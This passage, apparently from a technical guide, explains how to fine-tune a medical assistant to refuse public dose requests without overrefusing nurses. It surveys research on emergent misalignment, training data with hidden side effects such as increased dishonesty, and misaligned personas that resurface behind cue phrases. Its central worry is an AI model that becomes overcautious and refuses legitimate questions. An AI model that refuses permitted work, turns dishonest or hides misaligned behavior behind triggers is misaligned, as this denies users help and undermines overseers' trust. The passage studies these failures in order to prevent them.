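There was a second way for the goblins to spread. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. (The data also contained a suspicious number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

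OpenAI used a reward over many training runs, whereas the company's edit uses a handful of written replies. The case is also one company's account of its own model. But it is directly relevant to the plan to treat the hospital and the pharmacy chain differently. If the company trains the assistant to decline nurses' questions only when the pharmacy's instructions are present, the training data will contain the right condition, as OpenAI's did, but the assistant might still decline more often on the hospital's wards.

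### Do narrow datasets exaggerate the problem?

Many researchers doubt that experiments like these reveal much about how developers normally train models. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives three reasons. Training on one kind of data leaves the rest of the model's behavior unconstrained, whereas a broad mix would penalize strange behavior elsewhere. Narrow training can also make the trained concept so prominent inside the model that it comes up when the model discusses other subjects. Finally, what the model learns may be fragile and disappear when the context changes slightly.

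There is good evidence for the second reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on random web text, and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first few words. The difference revealed what the training had been about. When they added it as a steering vector, a model trained on risky financial advice answered an unrelated request by recommending high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

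The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but some models then learned the intended facts less well.

Emergent misalignment also seems to require a high proportion of bad training examples. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which it appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Some findings about it also result from unintended patterns in the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more bad advice didn't bring it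 back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result casts more doubt on claims about reversing it than on its existence.

Training data can look less strange than insecure code and still have side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to create 6,575 small training sets, of about 150 examples each, that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions and answers apologizes repeatedly when criticized. When 21 machine learning researchers read some of the datasets and guessed the side effect, they were right 63% of the time, where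 chance was 50%. Language models rated many of the datasets as natural as real training data, and the insecure code as far less natural.

Because the researchers searched for surprising side effects, their collection doesn't show how often a developer would cause one by accident. The effects were often modest, and some didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the training. But accidents do happen in commercial training. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues mention that a business-skills dataset Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. As with the goblins, the model had gone through large and varied training.

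The objection is therefore mostly right about the numbers. Nobody should expect an ordinary training run to produce misaligned answers 20% or 50% of the time. But this should not reassure the company much, because fine-tuning an assistant on twelve transcripts is about as narrow as training gets. In that respect, the research datasets are a good comparison.

They are also a poor comparison because the company's replies are meant to protect people. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good replies hardly became more misaligned, so the assistant probably won't start recommending hitmen. It is more likely to become too cautious. If every training reply declines to answer something, the model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to decline any question, which brings the company back toward the empty list of required features.

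## Keeping a fine-tuned change within its scope

The engineer has several ways to keep the twelve rewritten replies from producing a general habit of declining. Some require somebody to write out where the change should stop, while others only require naming the bad habit. A few require no foreknowledge, but this is mostly not an advantage.

### Training less, or training fewer layers

The obvious remedy is to train more gently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured the same behavior in other domains. For each pair of domains, most runs fell close to a single line, whichever model they used:

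Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the share of bad answers in the training domain, p_out is the share in another domain, and α and β are the line's intercept and slope. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line, so when these changes made the behavior spread less, it was mostly because the model had learned less of it.

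Training only three of a model's layers did change the slope. From medical to do-it-yourself (DIY) advice, the slope was 0.63 when training the first three layers and 0.37 when training the last three. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84% and the rate of unsafe DIY advice starts at 10%, the DIY rate ends at about 26% with a slope of 0.63 and about 18% with a slope of 0.37.

Nobody has to name the unwanted generalization for this to work. But for sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test refusals. A shallower slope would also have a drawback for the company, which wants the refusal to spread from English to Spanish.

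The outcome may also depend partly on training that the engineer can't redo. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that small networks whose parts had specialized during earlier training refused less on one task while learning to refuse another.

### One sentence, three kinds of prompt

In *RLVF*, Stephan and colleagues tried to specify the boundary automatically. Their method, C3PO, starts with a sentence of feedback, such as a request to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. GPT-4 then writes prompts where the feedback applies ("Write a basic Queue class in Python") and near-scope prompts where it doesn't (a question about C++ libraries). Unrelated prompts, such as one about the Haitian revolution, come from a public dataset.

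The model answers all of them as it normally would. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback. Training then minimizes

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near scope)

The first term, from direct preference optimization, falls as the revised answer becomes more likely relative to the original. The other two fall as the model becomes more likely to give its old answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much keeping the old behavior counts relative to learning the new one, so whoever chooses them balances the risk that the change spreads too far against the risk that it doesn't spread far enough.

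Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback, half of them their own and half written by GPT-4, on a model with 7 billion parameters. They scored how much better the new answers followed the feedback inside the scope, and how much behavior changed outside it:

| Method | Improvement inside the scope | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Train on in-scope preferences only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
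| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Training on in-scope examples alone changed behavior more outside the intended scope than within it. The paper reports that C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30% compared with prompting, though the averages in the table imply a reduction of about 70%.

The scores share a weakness because GPT-4 guessed the scope of each sentence, and the in-scope and near-scope test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. If the company's sentence were "don't tell the public how much of a prescription drug to take", GPT-4 would have to decide whether the woman who looks after her father is "the public". A model that learned GPT-4's answer would score well even if everyone at the company disagreed with it. A simple fix is to have a person label the near-scope prompts using the scope statement.

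Some later work on verbal feedback aims instead to avoid reducing comments to a score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model on responses paired with the comments themselves. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges such methods by how much of the feedback they preserve. But even a method that preserved every word of the company's sentence wouldn't settle whom the sentence covers.

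### Pairs on either side of the boundary

The closest published experiment to the company's problem is about politics. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Training it only on refusals of manipulative requests raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but also raised its refusal rate on the safe questions in *XSTest*, which aren't specifically about politics, from 2% to 74%. The company should expect roughly the same excess of refusals if it trains on twelve replies that all decline.

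Adding ordinary requests with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data made the model refuse fewer safe questions, especially when the model had written the answers itself. In one comparison, it refused 15.2% of the safe questions when the added answers came from elsewhere, and 5.2% when they were its own answers, checked to exclude refusals.

To address errors close to the boundary, the researchers generated pairs of prompts on the same topic, one manipulative and one legitimate, much like the contrast cases in a scope statement. Adding about 5,000 of the legitimate ones to the training data cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

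This looks like an excellent trade, and for many developers it would be. The company, however, thinks that giving a dose to a member of the public is nine times as bad as refusing a nurse. If its edit had these error rates, the harm from 100 questions on each side would be

- without the pairs: 9 × 8.12 + 32.94 ≈ 106
- with the pairs: 9 × 12.28 + 4.16 ≈ 115

so the pairs would make things slightly worse. They pay off only if a missed refusal is less than about seven times as bad as a wrongful one. The company could respond by adding more refusals close to the boundary, but it would have to notice the problem first.

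López-Ávila and colleagues tested mainly one model on only one topic, and they generated their pairs with a program. They call the boundary a normative choice rather than an objective fact, so a company that copied the method would still have to check which side of the boundary each prompt is on.

### Data that shows what should stay the same

Researchers use the term selective generalization for the goal of getting a model to generalize the wanted part of its training and not the unwanted part. A common approach since 2025 is to add a limited amount of data that shows what should stay the same. The engineer can mix this data into the training set or use it to calculate a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

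Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several methods by training a 7-billion-parameter model to give bad medical advice. For the test, they treated the bad advice as the change they wanted, and misaligned answers to general questions as overreach:

| Remedy | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad medical advice |
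|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Mix in 5% random harmless conversations | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Mix in 5% selected harmless conversations | 1.5% | 52.4% |

These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the penalty clearly prevented some of the intended learning. The penalized model did even worse on arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, staying at 0% or 1% accuracy where ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%. One likely reason is that Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training examples, which discouraged changes where the model was supposed to change. López-Ávila and colleagues applied theirs only to the harmless examples.

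To select conversations, Kaczér and colleagues first deliberately trained several models to be misaligned, using other data. They then chose harmless answers to which these models gave a much lower probability than an aligned model did. They therefore had to know what kind of failure to look for, but not where it would appear. They also removed refusals, because too many refusals made the trained model's answers less coherent.

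A method can do well on a test like this merely by stopping training from spreading. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object that developers rarely want that, and used nine tests in which both the wanted and the unwanted trait would normally generalize. One trained a model to answer in French, using examples that also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. A KL penalty on unrelated conversations did worst overall. The objection applies to the company, since an edit that worked only on the twelve transcripts would not affect any nurses but would also fail to reach most of the public.

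### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning changes the model's activations during training instead of changing the training data. The researcher first finds a direction that represents an unwanted concept. At each training step, the method removes that direction from the activations, using the same subtraction that removed a neighbor's direction from the steering vector. The model can't use the concept to fit the examples, so it has to learn another way to fit them.

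*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports success on three tasks. On one of them, emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned responses tenfold without hurting performance on data like the training examples. It needed no examples of the situations where the model would otherwise have gone wrong. But in the nine tests by Riché and colleagues, it did worse on average than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one.

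The method is a poor fit for the company because the researcher has to pick a concept to remove. Removing the direction for refusing makes it hard for the assistant to learn to refuse anyone, and removing the direction for "a clinician is asking" makes it hard for the assistant to learn to treat nurses differently. The method suits an unwanted concept that the wanted behavior doesn't depend on, such as malice in a model that is learning to write code.

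### Asking for the unwanted behavior

In inoculation prompting, the engineer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to every training example, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

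According to the researchers, the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer with a probability of 0.01% without the instruction and 95% with it. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 9.2 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so with the instruction the model has hardly anything left to learn about answering in Spanish. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers first taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation too.

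Inoculation requires someone to describe the unwanted trait, but a rough description can be enough. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommends trying several instructions on the original model and using the one that best elicits the behavior. Results vary, and in the medical test by Kaczér and colleagues, inoculation only halved misaligned answers, from 19.8% to 9.8%.

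The instruction also has to be something the model can follow. Riché and colleagues avoid this by training the unwanted trait into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They attach the adapter while the model learns the main task, then remove it. This worked for a cipher the model couldn't write on request and for hate speech it refused to produce. Versions of the method offered the best trade-offs on average across the nine tests, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

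Overlap is again a problem for the company, because declining to give the public a dose is one case of declining medical questions, whereas Spanish and capital letters are separate traits. An instruction to "decline all medical questions" would therefore make the wanted replies unsurprising too, and the assistant might go back to giving doses once the instruction was removed. A narrower instruction, such as "decline when nurses ask", probably wouldn't do much because it doesn't describe anything in the twelve transcripts.

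### When the behavior hides behind a cue

Inoculation is meant to tie the unwanted behavior to an instruction that nobody will use again, but similar instructions can also trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate models against the Hitler persona. Most of the models rarely or never answered "Hitler" when asked their name without the instruction, but they nearly always did with it. Some also answered "Hitler" when told never to adopt any unexpected characters, an instruction that shares most of the words but has the opposite meaning.

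Mixing in good data can also leave misaligned behavior that appears mainly when prompts resemble the bad data. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of general questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples.

Repairing the model afterwards works better, but not perfectly. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 harmless examples and still found misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the code-like format, about ten times the rate for questions without that format.

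Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced such leaks by using the inoculation prompt on all examples except the 5% that showed only the wanted trait. They gave those examples a variety of ordinary instructions instead, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six tests, the unwanted trait leaked less than with inoculation alone, and on average the models kept more of the wanted one. Including an example with the unwanted trait in this group increased the leaks, while leaving out a suitable example made little difference, so doubtful examples are better left out.

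The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization, from 2026, attributes the unwanted spread of a trained behavior to tokens (the units of text a model reads) that all prompts share. For instance, every conversation with a chat model contains the same formatting around each message. If training attaches the new behavior to that formatting, the behavior can appear in any other conversation. The remedy is to limit how training changes the model's processing of the shared tokens, which doesn't require predicting where the behavior would spread.

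This could plausibly keep a dosing edit out of conversations about Python. It seems less promising for nurses, because their questions share much more than formatting with the transcripts, including the drug names and the word "dose". The results from Dubiński and colleagues don't test the hypothesis, but they suggest a further worry, that a behavior that can't attach to what all prompts share may attach to whatever is distinctive about the training prompts.

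### Which remedy fits the dosing edit

| Remedy | What someone must know beforehand | Cost | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the last layers | Nothing about the unwanted behavior | Very low | Five models; worked for unsafe advice, not sycophancy | Limits wanted spread too |
| C3PO and boundary pairs | Cases on both sides of the boundary | Hundreds or thousands of prompts, plus checking | 100 pieces of feedback; one political topic | Whoever writes the prompts gets the boundary wrong |
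| KL penalty | What should stay the same | Little extra computation | Strong against misalignment; worst overall in nine mixed tests | The model learns too little |
| Mixing in selected data | The kind of failure to expect | About 5% more data, plus models trained to fail | Four datasets of harmful examples | Failures remain behind cues |
| Concept ablation | A direction for the unwanted concept | Access to activations, and work to find the direction | Three tasks; mixed results in a later comparison | Removes something the wanted behavior needs |
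| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | Almost none | Several kinds of trait and model | Similar prompts bring the trait back |
| Restraining shared tokens | Which tokens all prompts share | A modified training procedure | A proposed mechanism | Probably little help with near cases |

The company should use boundary examples. Remedies that require no foreknowledge don't distinguish wanted spread from unwanted spread, and the company wants its refusal to apply to Spanish speakers but not to nurses. It has already done the part that takes the most effort, which is writing a scope statement that specifies this.

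The engineer can start by changing one feature at a time in each of the twelve transcripts, as in the five contrast cases, which gives 60 variants. The assistant should answer in 48 of them, because a nurse is asking, the drug is paracetamol, the patient is a dog, or the question is about side effects. It should decline in the other 12, which are in Spanish. A language model can then produce more examples from these by changing the drugs and the wording, as long as a person checks the labels.

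The engineer should train on the original assistant's replies for the cases where the assistant should answer, given how much this helped López-Ávila and colleagues. A pharmacist needs to read the replies first, though, because training on them preserves any errors, such as wrong doses.

Both kinds of example should also appear under varied instructions, including the hospital's and the pharmacy chain's. If every refusal in the training data came with the pharmacy chain's instructions and every answer with the hospital's, the assistant could learn to base its decision on the instructions and ignore who is asking.

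To find the cases nobody thought of, the company can borrow the selection method from Kaczér and colleagues. The engineer trains a throwaway copy of the assistant on refusals alone to make it overcautious, then ranks real customer questions by how much less likely the copy is than the original assistant to give the original answer. Some of the top questions will be ones the edit should cover, such as a dose request in Portuguese. Others may be a vet's question about sedating a horse or a novelist's about how a character might be poisoned, and before the real training starts, someone has to decide how the assistant should handle those.

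## Measuring overreach and underreach, and deciding whether to accept the edit

The engineer has trained an edited assistant. To decide whether to release it, the company needs to measure underreach and overreach.

### Two rates

Let f be the original model and f* the edited one. The engineer collects a set I of test questions inside the intended scope and a set N of test questions outside it. Then

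underreach = (questions in I where f* doesn't show the new behavior) ÷ |I|

overreach = (questions in N where f* behaves differently from f) ÷ |N|

where |I| and |N| are the numbers of questions in the two sets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, measure the same things from the other side. Their "edit success" is one minus underreach, and their "behavior preservation" is one minus overreach.

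The engineer should compare the two models question by question, because overall refusal rates can hide changes. If the original assistant refuses 10 of 100 nurses and the edited one refuses 10 different nurses, both refuse 10%, although the edit changed 20 answers. Models vary from one run to the next, so the engineer should also run the original twice and count how many answers change. If 3% change, an overreach of 3% is probably noise.

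Without the unedited model's score as a baseline, mistakes it already made can look like damage from the edit. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested an editor called INLAY on questions whose answers an edit should have left alone. With INLAY, an older model called GPT-J answered 5.1% of them correctly. The unedited model had answered 17.0% correctly, so the edit can have turned at most 17% of the answers from right to wrong, rather than the 95% that the edited model's score alone would suggest.

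Near and distant cases also need separate measurements, since edits tend to do the most damage close to the boundary. Goyal and Daumé made a similar split for steering, distinguishing three kinds of specificity and measuring each as a change from the unsteered model.

### One assistant, two verdicts

Suppose the engineer asks the edited assistant 100 questions of each of five kinds. The original assistant refused none of them. (These numbers are invented.)

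| Who asks, and for what | Refused after the edit |
|---|---|
| A member of the public, for a dose of a prescription drug | 96% |
| A member of the public, for the label dose of an over-the-counter drug | 70% |
| A nurse, for a dose | 60% |
| A pet owner, for a dose for the pet | 40% |
| Anyone, a general health question | 5% |

According to the company's scope statement, only the first row is inside the scope. Underreach is therefore 4%, and overreach is

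(70 + 60 + 40 + 5) ÷ 4 = 43.75%

Now suppose a colleague wrote the test instead, and believed the edit should also cover over-the-counter drugs and pets. With the first, second and fourth rows inside the scope, underreach is (4 + 30 + 60) ÷ 3 ≈ 31.3% and overreach is (60 + 5) ÷ 2 = 32.5%. The assistant's replies are the same, but the first test suggests that the engineer should mainly narrow the edit, while the second suggests that the engineer also needs to extend it a good deal further. Whoever writes the test therefore decides the scope again, after the company decided it before the edit.

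The test's author also decides how many questions of each kind to include, which changes the measured overreach. Under the original scope statement, suppose that 720 of 900 questions outside the scope are general health questions and 60 are of each of the other three kinds. The assistant then refuses 36 + 42 + 36 + 24 = 138 of them, and overreach drops from 43.75% to 15.3%. If the author instead keeps the original 400 questions and adds 3,600 about Python and recipes, none of which the assistant refuses, overreach is 175 out of 4,000, or 4.4%. A manager who sees only that last figure won't know that the assistant turns away most nurses. The company should check the rate for each kind of question before any average.

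### Tests with nothing to leave alone

Researchers who edit facts in models usually call the absence of overreach "locality", and many still test it with questions far from the edit. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of editing who leads Mexico, then asking for the capital of France. *MuEdit* (2026) also defines locality using samples unrelated to the edit. An edit that made a model answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" to every question about Mexico could pass such a test.

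Singh found a set of tests with an even bigger gap. INLAY stores each edit as a row in a table and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each query, the system can recite the stored answer, reason from the retrieved evidence, or ignore the edits and answer as usual. This design let Singh try all three actions on each of 1,689 queries, from three datasets and in three formats, and see which ones worked.

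A perfect scope classifier, which always picked the best action, got 78.74% of the queries right. One line of code that did not have the option of ignoring the edits scored the same, both overall and in each of the nine combinations of dataset and format. Ignoring the edits worked on only 19 queries, and on each of them another action also worked.

This happened because every query asked about an edited fact, so the old answer was always wrong. A system like SERAC would do just as well on these queries if its scope classifier marked every query as covered by a stored edit.

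Singh then deleted the relevant edit from the table for about half the queries, so the correct behavior for those queries was to ignore the remaining edits. The perfect classifier now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. This confirms the explanation, but Singh warns that deleting edits creates artificial negative examples, so the figure doesn't measure how much a good classifier would help real users.

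Singh concludes that current editing benchmarks can't measure scope decisions at all, which is a little too sweeping. Mitchell and colleagues' test of SERAC included hard questions outside the scope. CounterFact, one of Singh's three datasets, also includes separate questions about neighboring subjects, and Singh reports scores on them elsewhere in the paper, though neighboring subjects may be the easier kind of near case.

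### The same subject, a different question

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a test of whether other answers are preserved might ask about a neighboring subject, such as where the Louvre is, or about the same subject, such as who designed the Eiffel Tower. Chen and colleagues added same-subject questions to CounterFact and found that SERAC preserved 89.3% of answers about neighboring subjects but only 33.1% of answers about the same subject.

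Chen and colleagues think SERAC's classifier had learned to rely too heavily on the subject. When they trained it with similar questions as negative examples, it preserved 63.4% of same-subject answers and still preserved 89.4% of answers about neighboring subjects. Their own system, which stores edits as written notes and asks a language model whether the notes answer the question, preserved 95.9% and 97.0%, respectively. These 2024 results cover methods from that time, and SERAC may have looked worse because it was trained and tested on different datasets. Tests still need to include same-subject questions, because anyone who had tested only neighboring subjects would have thought SERAC was fairly safe.

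They also found that SERAC underreached on simple yes-or-no questions. After an edit that made Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister, it answered "Is it true that Boris Johnson is the Prime Minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson" instead of "yes". It got all 512 questions of this form wrong.

Test labels can be wrong too. Chen and colleagues had people inspect 128 examples from CounterFact and found wrong labels for 12.5% of the questions inside the scope and 36.9% of those outside it. An engineer who measured 20% overreach with labels like these would learn very little about how often the edit actually overreached.

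Some newer benchmarks sort near cases by what they share with the edit. *UniEdit* (2025) separates questions that share the subject, the relation, the object or some combination of these. It also tests whether a new answer erases other correct ones. For example, an edit that gives Prince a new sibling shouldn't make the model stop naming his sister Tyka. FINE-KED, a dataset from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), sorts questions about an edit's subject into three levels of difficulty. The company can sort its five contrast cases by which feature is missing and report a separate rate for each.

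### Harmless questions near a forgotten topic

A harmless question can also come close to the boundary because of the text around it. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They asked the models ordinary exam questions, both alone and with a hazardous question in front, and scored only the answer to the ordinary question.

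They define the loss as

Δ = U_ret − U_adj

where U_ret is accuracy on the ordinary questions and U_adj is accuracy when something from the forgotten topic is nearby. For one of their two models, Zephyr-7B, the results were:

| Version | Ordinary questions | After a hazardous question | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 55.9% | 2.2 |
| RMU | 56.5% | 29.5% | 27.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 24.5% | 33.0 |
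| RA² | 56.6% | 42.2% | 14.4 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. RMU is a common unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text. It lowered the model's score by less than two points on the ordinary questions and left it barely better than guessing on the others. The original model also loses 2.2 points, so unlearning accounts for about 24.8 of the 27.0 points the RMU model loses.

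In one example, after unlearning with RMU, the model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question followed a preface about a safety review that included words like "biosecurity", the model's reply began "This is a saaaa". Ling and colleagues' RA² pulls the disturbed activations toward those the model produces on ordinary text. The model does better with RA², but its accuracy after a hazardous question is still almost 14 points below the original model's.

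The company could easily adapt this test by writing conversations in which a user asks how many blood pressure tablets to take, gets a refusal, and then asks for help with a spreadsheet. The assistant may refuse the spreadsheet request too because of the earlier exchange, and a test made of single questions would not reveal this.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead looked for damage by asking harmless questions that shared keywords with the harmful text the models had unlearned. A language model wrote the questions. If the text described mixing two substances to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. The unlearned models had kept their scores on standard benchmarks, but 75.2% of these questions got replies that scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the original model could answer them. Many of the replies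 were incomplete or gibberish. Counting only refusals would have missed these failures, so the company should also check the quality of the answers.

Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for failures, and 98.7% of the questions it produced got the lowest score. They kept only questions that had already drawn the worst replies, so this figure is not a failure rate. The search helps find near cases nobody had thought of, but the company needs a random sample of real questions to estimate how often users will run into them.

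### Change on other traits

Near cases don't cover habits that have nothing to do with the topic of the edit. A broader check is to measure many traits before and after and see which ones moved. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, describe AI agents by 23 traits, such as when an agent asks the user questions or how it corrects its mistakes. Each trait has several possible labels. If p_k is the share of tasks with label k before a change and q_k is the share afterwards, the size of the change is

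d = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

For example, an agent might ask no questions in 70% of tasks and ask beforehand in the other 30%. If an edit changes the split to 50% and 50%, d is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

Song and colleagues instructed Google's Gemma 4 31B to show its rarest behavior on one trait at a time. The target trait moved by 0.294 on average and the other 22 by 0.100. For 6 of the 23 traits, the target moved no more than the average of the others. The instructions also underreached badly, raising the requested behavior from an average of 3.6% of cases to only 23.0%.

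The largest spillover came from an instruction to drift from the user's request to a related topic. The model complied every time, and its other traits moved by 0.545 on average. Much of this looks like a consequence of the instruction rather than a side effect, since an agent that ignores the task will handle the task's requirements differently. Some of the traits are also linked. In data from 14 models, knowing how often an agent searched the web removed about two thirds of the uncertainty about when it searched. So someone has to decide which traits should move together before a table of changes can show how much is overreach.

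Part of the 0.100 is probably also due to chance, because two batches of runs from an unchanged model would differ a little. The company could measure this difference by comparing two batches of runs from the original assistant.

For the dosing edit, the list of habits to check might include apologizing, hedging, reply length, and refusing legal and financial questions. Checking only those habits would miss any that nobody thought to list. For example, nobody would have listed mentions of goblins in advance, and OpenAI found that habit by noticing how heavily one personality used the word.

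### How many questions are enough

Suppose the edited assistant answers 300 questions about Python and recipes, and every answer is as good as before. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assistant that fails on 1% of such questions could therefore still pass all 300, with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If it gets 50,000 such questions a day, it would fail on about 500 of them.

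Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the highest rate compatible with no events, at a confidence of 1 − α, as

1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The limit is then about 1% with 300 tests and 22% with twelve, the number of transcripts the company started with. For more than about 30 tests, the limit is approximately 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, which is good advice here too.

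The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the engineer made the 300 questions by rewording 12 originals 25 times each, the assistant may treat all versions of an original alike. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each original and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 13, so the 300 questions are equivalent to about 23 independent ones, and a test with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

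The usual error bars also fail on small tests, because the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies their formula only for large samples. After 4 misses in 100 questions, the textbook formula based on the normal distribution gives a range from 0.2% to 7.8%, while an exact method gives 1.1% to 9.9%. After no misses, the textbook formula gives a range of zero width, as if the engineer knew the rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that these intervals are unreliable on small test sets, whether the questions are independent or come in clusters. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

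Misclassified replies are another source of error. An engineer with thousands of replies will probably have a language model classify each as a refusal or an answer. The model might count "I can't tell you how much to take, but most adults take two" as a refusal because of how it starts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends having people label a random sample and using the difference between their labels and the model's to correct the total. Suppose the model marks 40% of 900 replies as changed. A pharmacist reads a random 100 of them and marks 46 as changed, while the model marked 41 of the same 100. The corrected estimate is 40% + (46% − 41%) = 45%.

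Arawjo's simulations suggest that this step is needed even when the model and the human labelers mostly agree, which is when researchers often skip it. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A judge can be right about nearly every reply and still err consistently in favor of one edit, perhaps because that edit makes refusals more polite. With enough replies, even a small consistent error will look like a real difference between the edits.

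### Choosing between two edits

Suppose the engineer has made two edits. Edit A is the one above, with 4% underreach and 43.75% overreach. Edit B, which the engineer trained with more boundary examples, has 15% underreach and 10% overreach. To choose between them, the company needs to know how many questions of each kind it gets, and it needs w, the number of wrong refusals that are as bad as one miss. Then

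harm = w × misses + wrong refusals

Out of every 1,000 relevant questions, suppose 100 are inside the scope and 900 are near cases outside it. Edit A misses 4 and wrongly refuses 393.75 on average, while edit B misses 15 and wrongly refuses 90. Edit A is better only if

4w + 393.75 < 15w + 90

which means that w has to be greater than 303.75 ÷ 11, or about 28. The company has been using a w of 9:

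| Choice | Misses | Wrong refusals | Harm when w is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Edit A | 4 | 393.75 | about 430 |
| Edit B | 15 | 90 | 225 |

So the company should prefer edit B. It should also compare both edits with the unedited assistant, because an edit can make the assistant worse. If w were 3, edit A would cause more harm than making no edit, while edit B would still cause less.

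The choice also depends on who uses the assistant. If half of the 1,000 questions were inside the scope, edit A would be better whenever w was above about 3, so with a w of 9 the company should choose A. A company that uses the proportions from its test set could easily pick the wrong edit.

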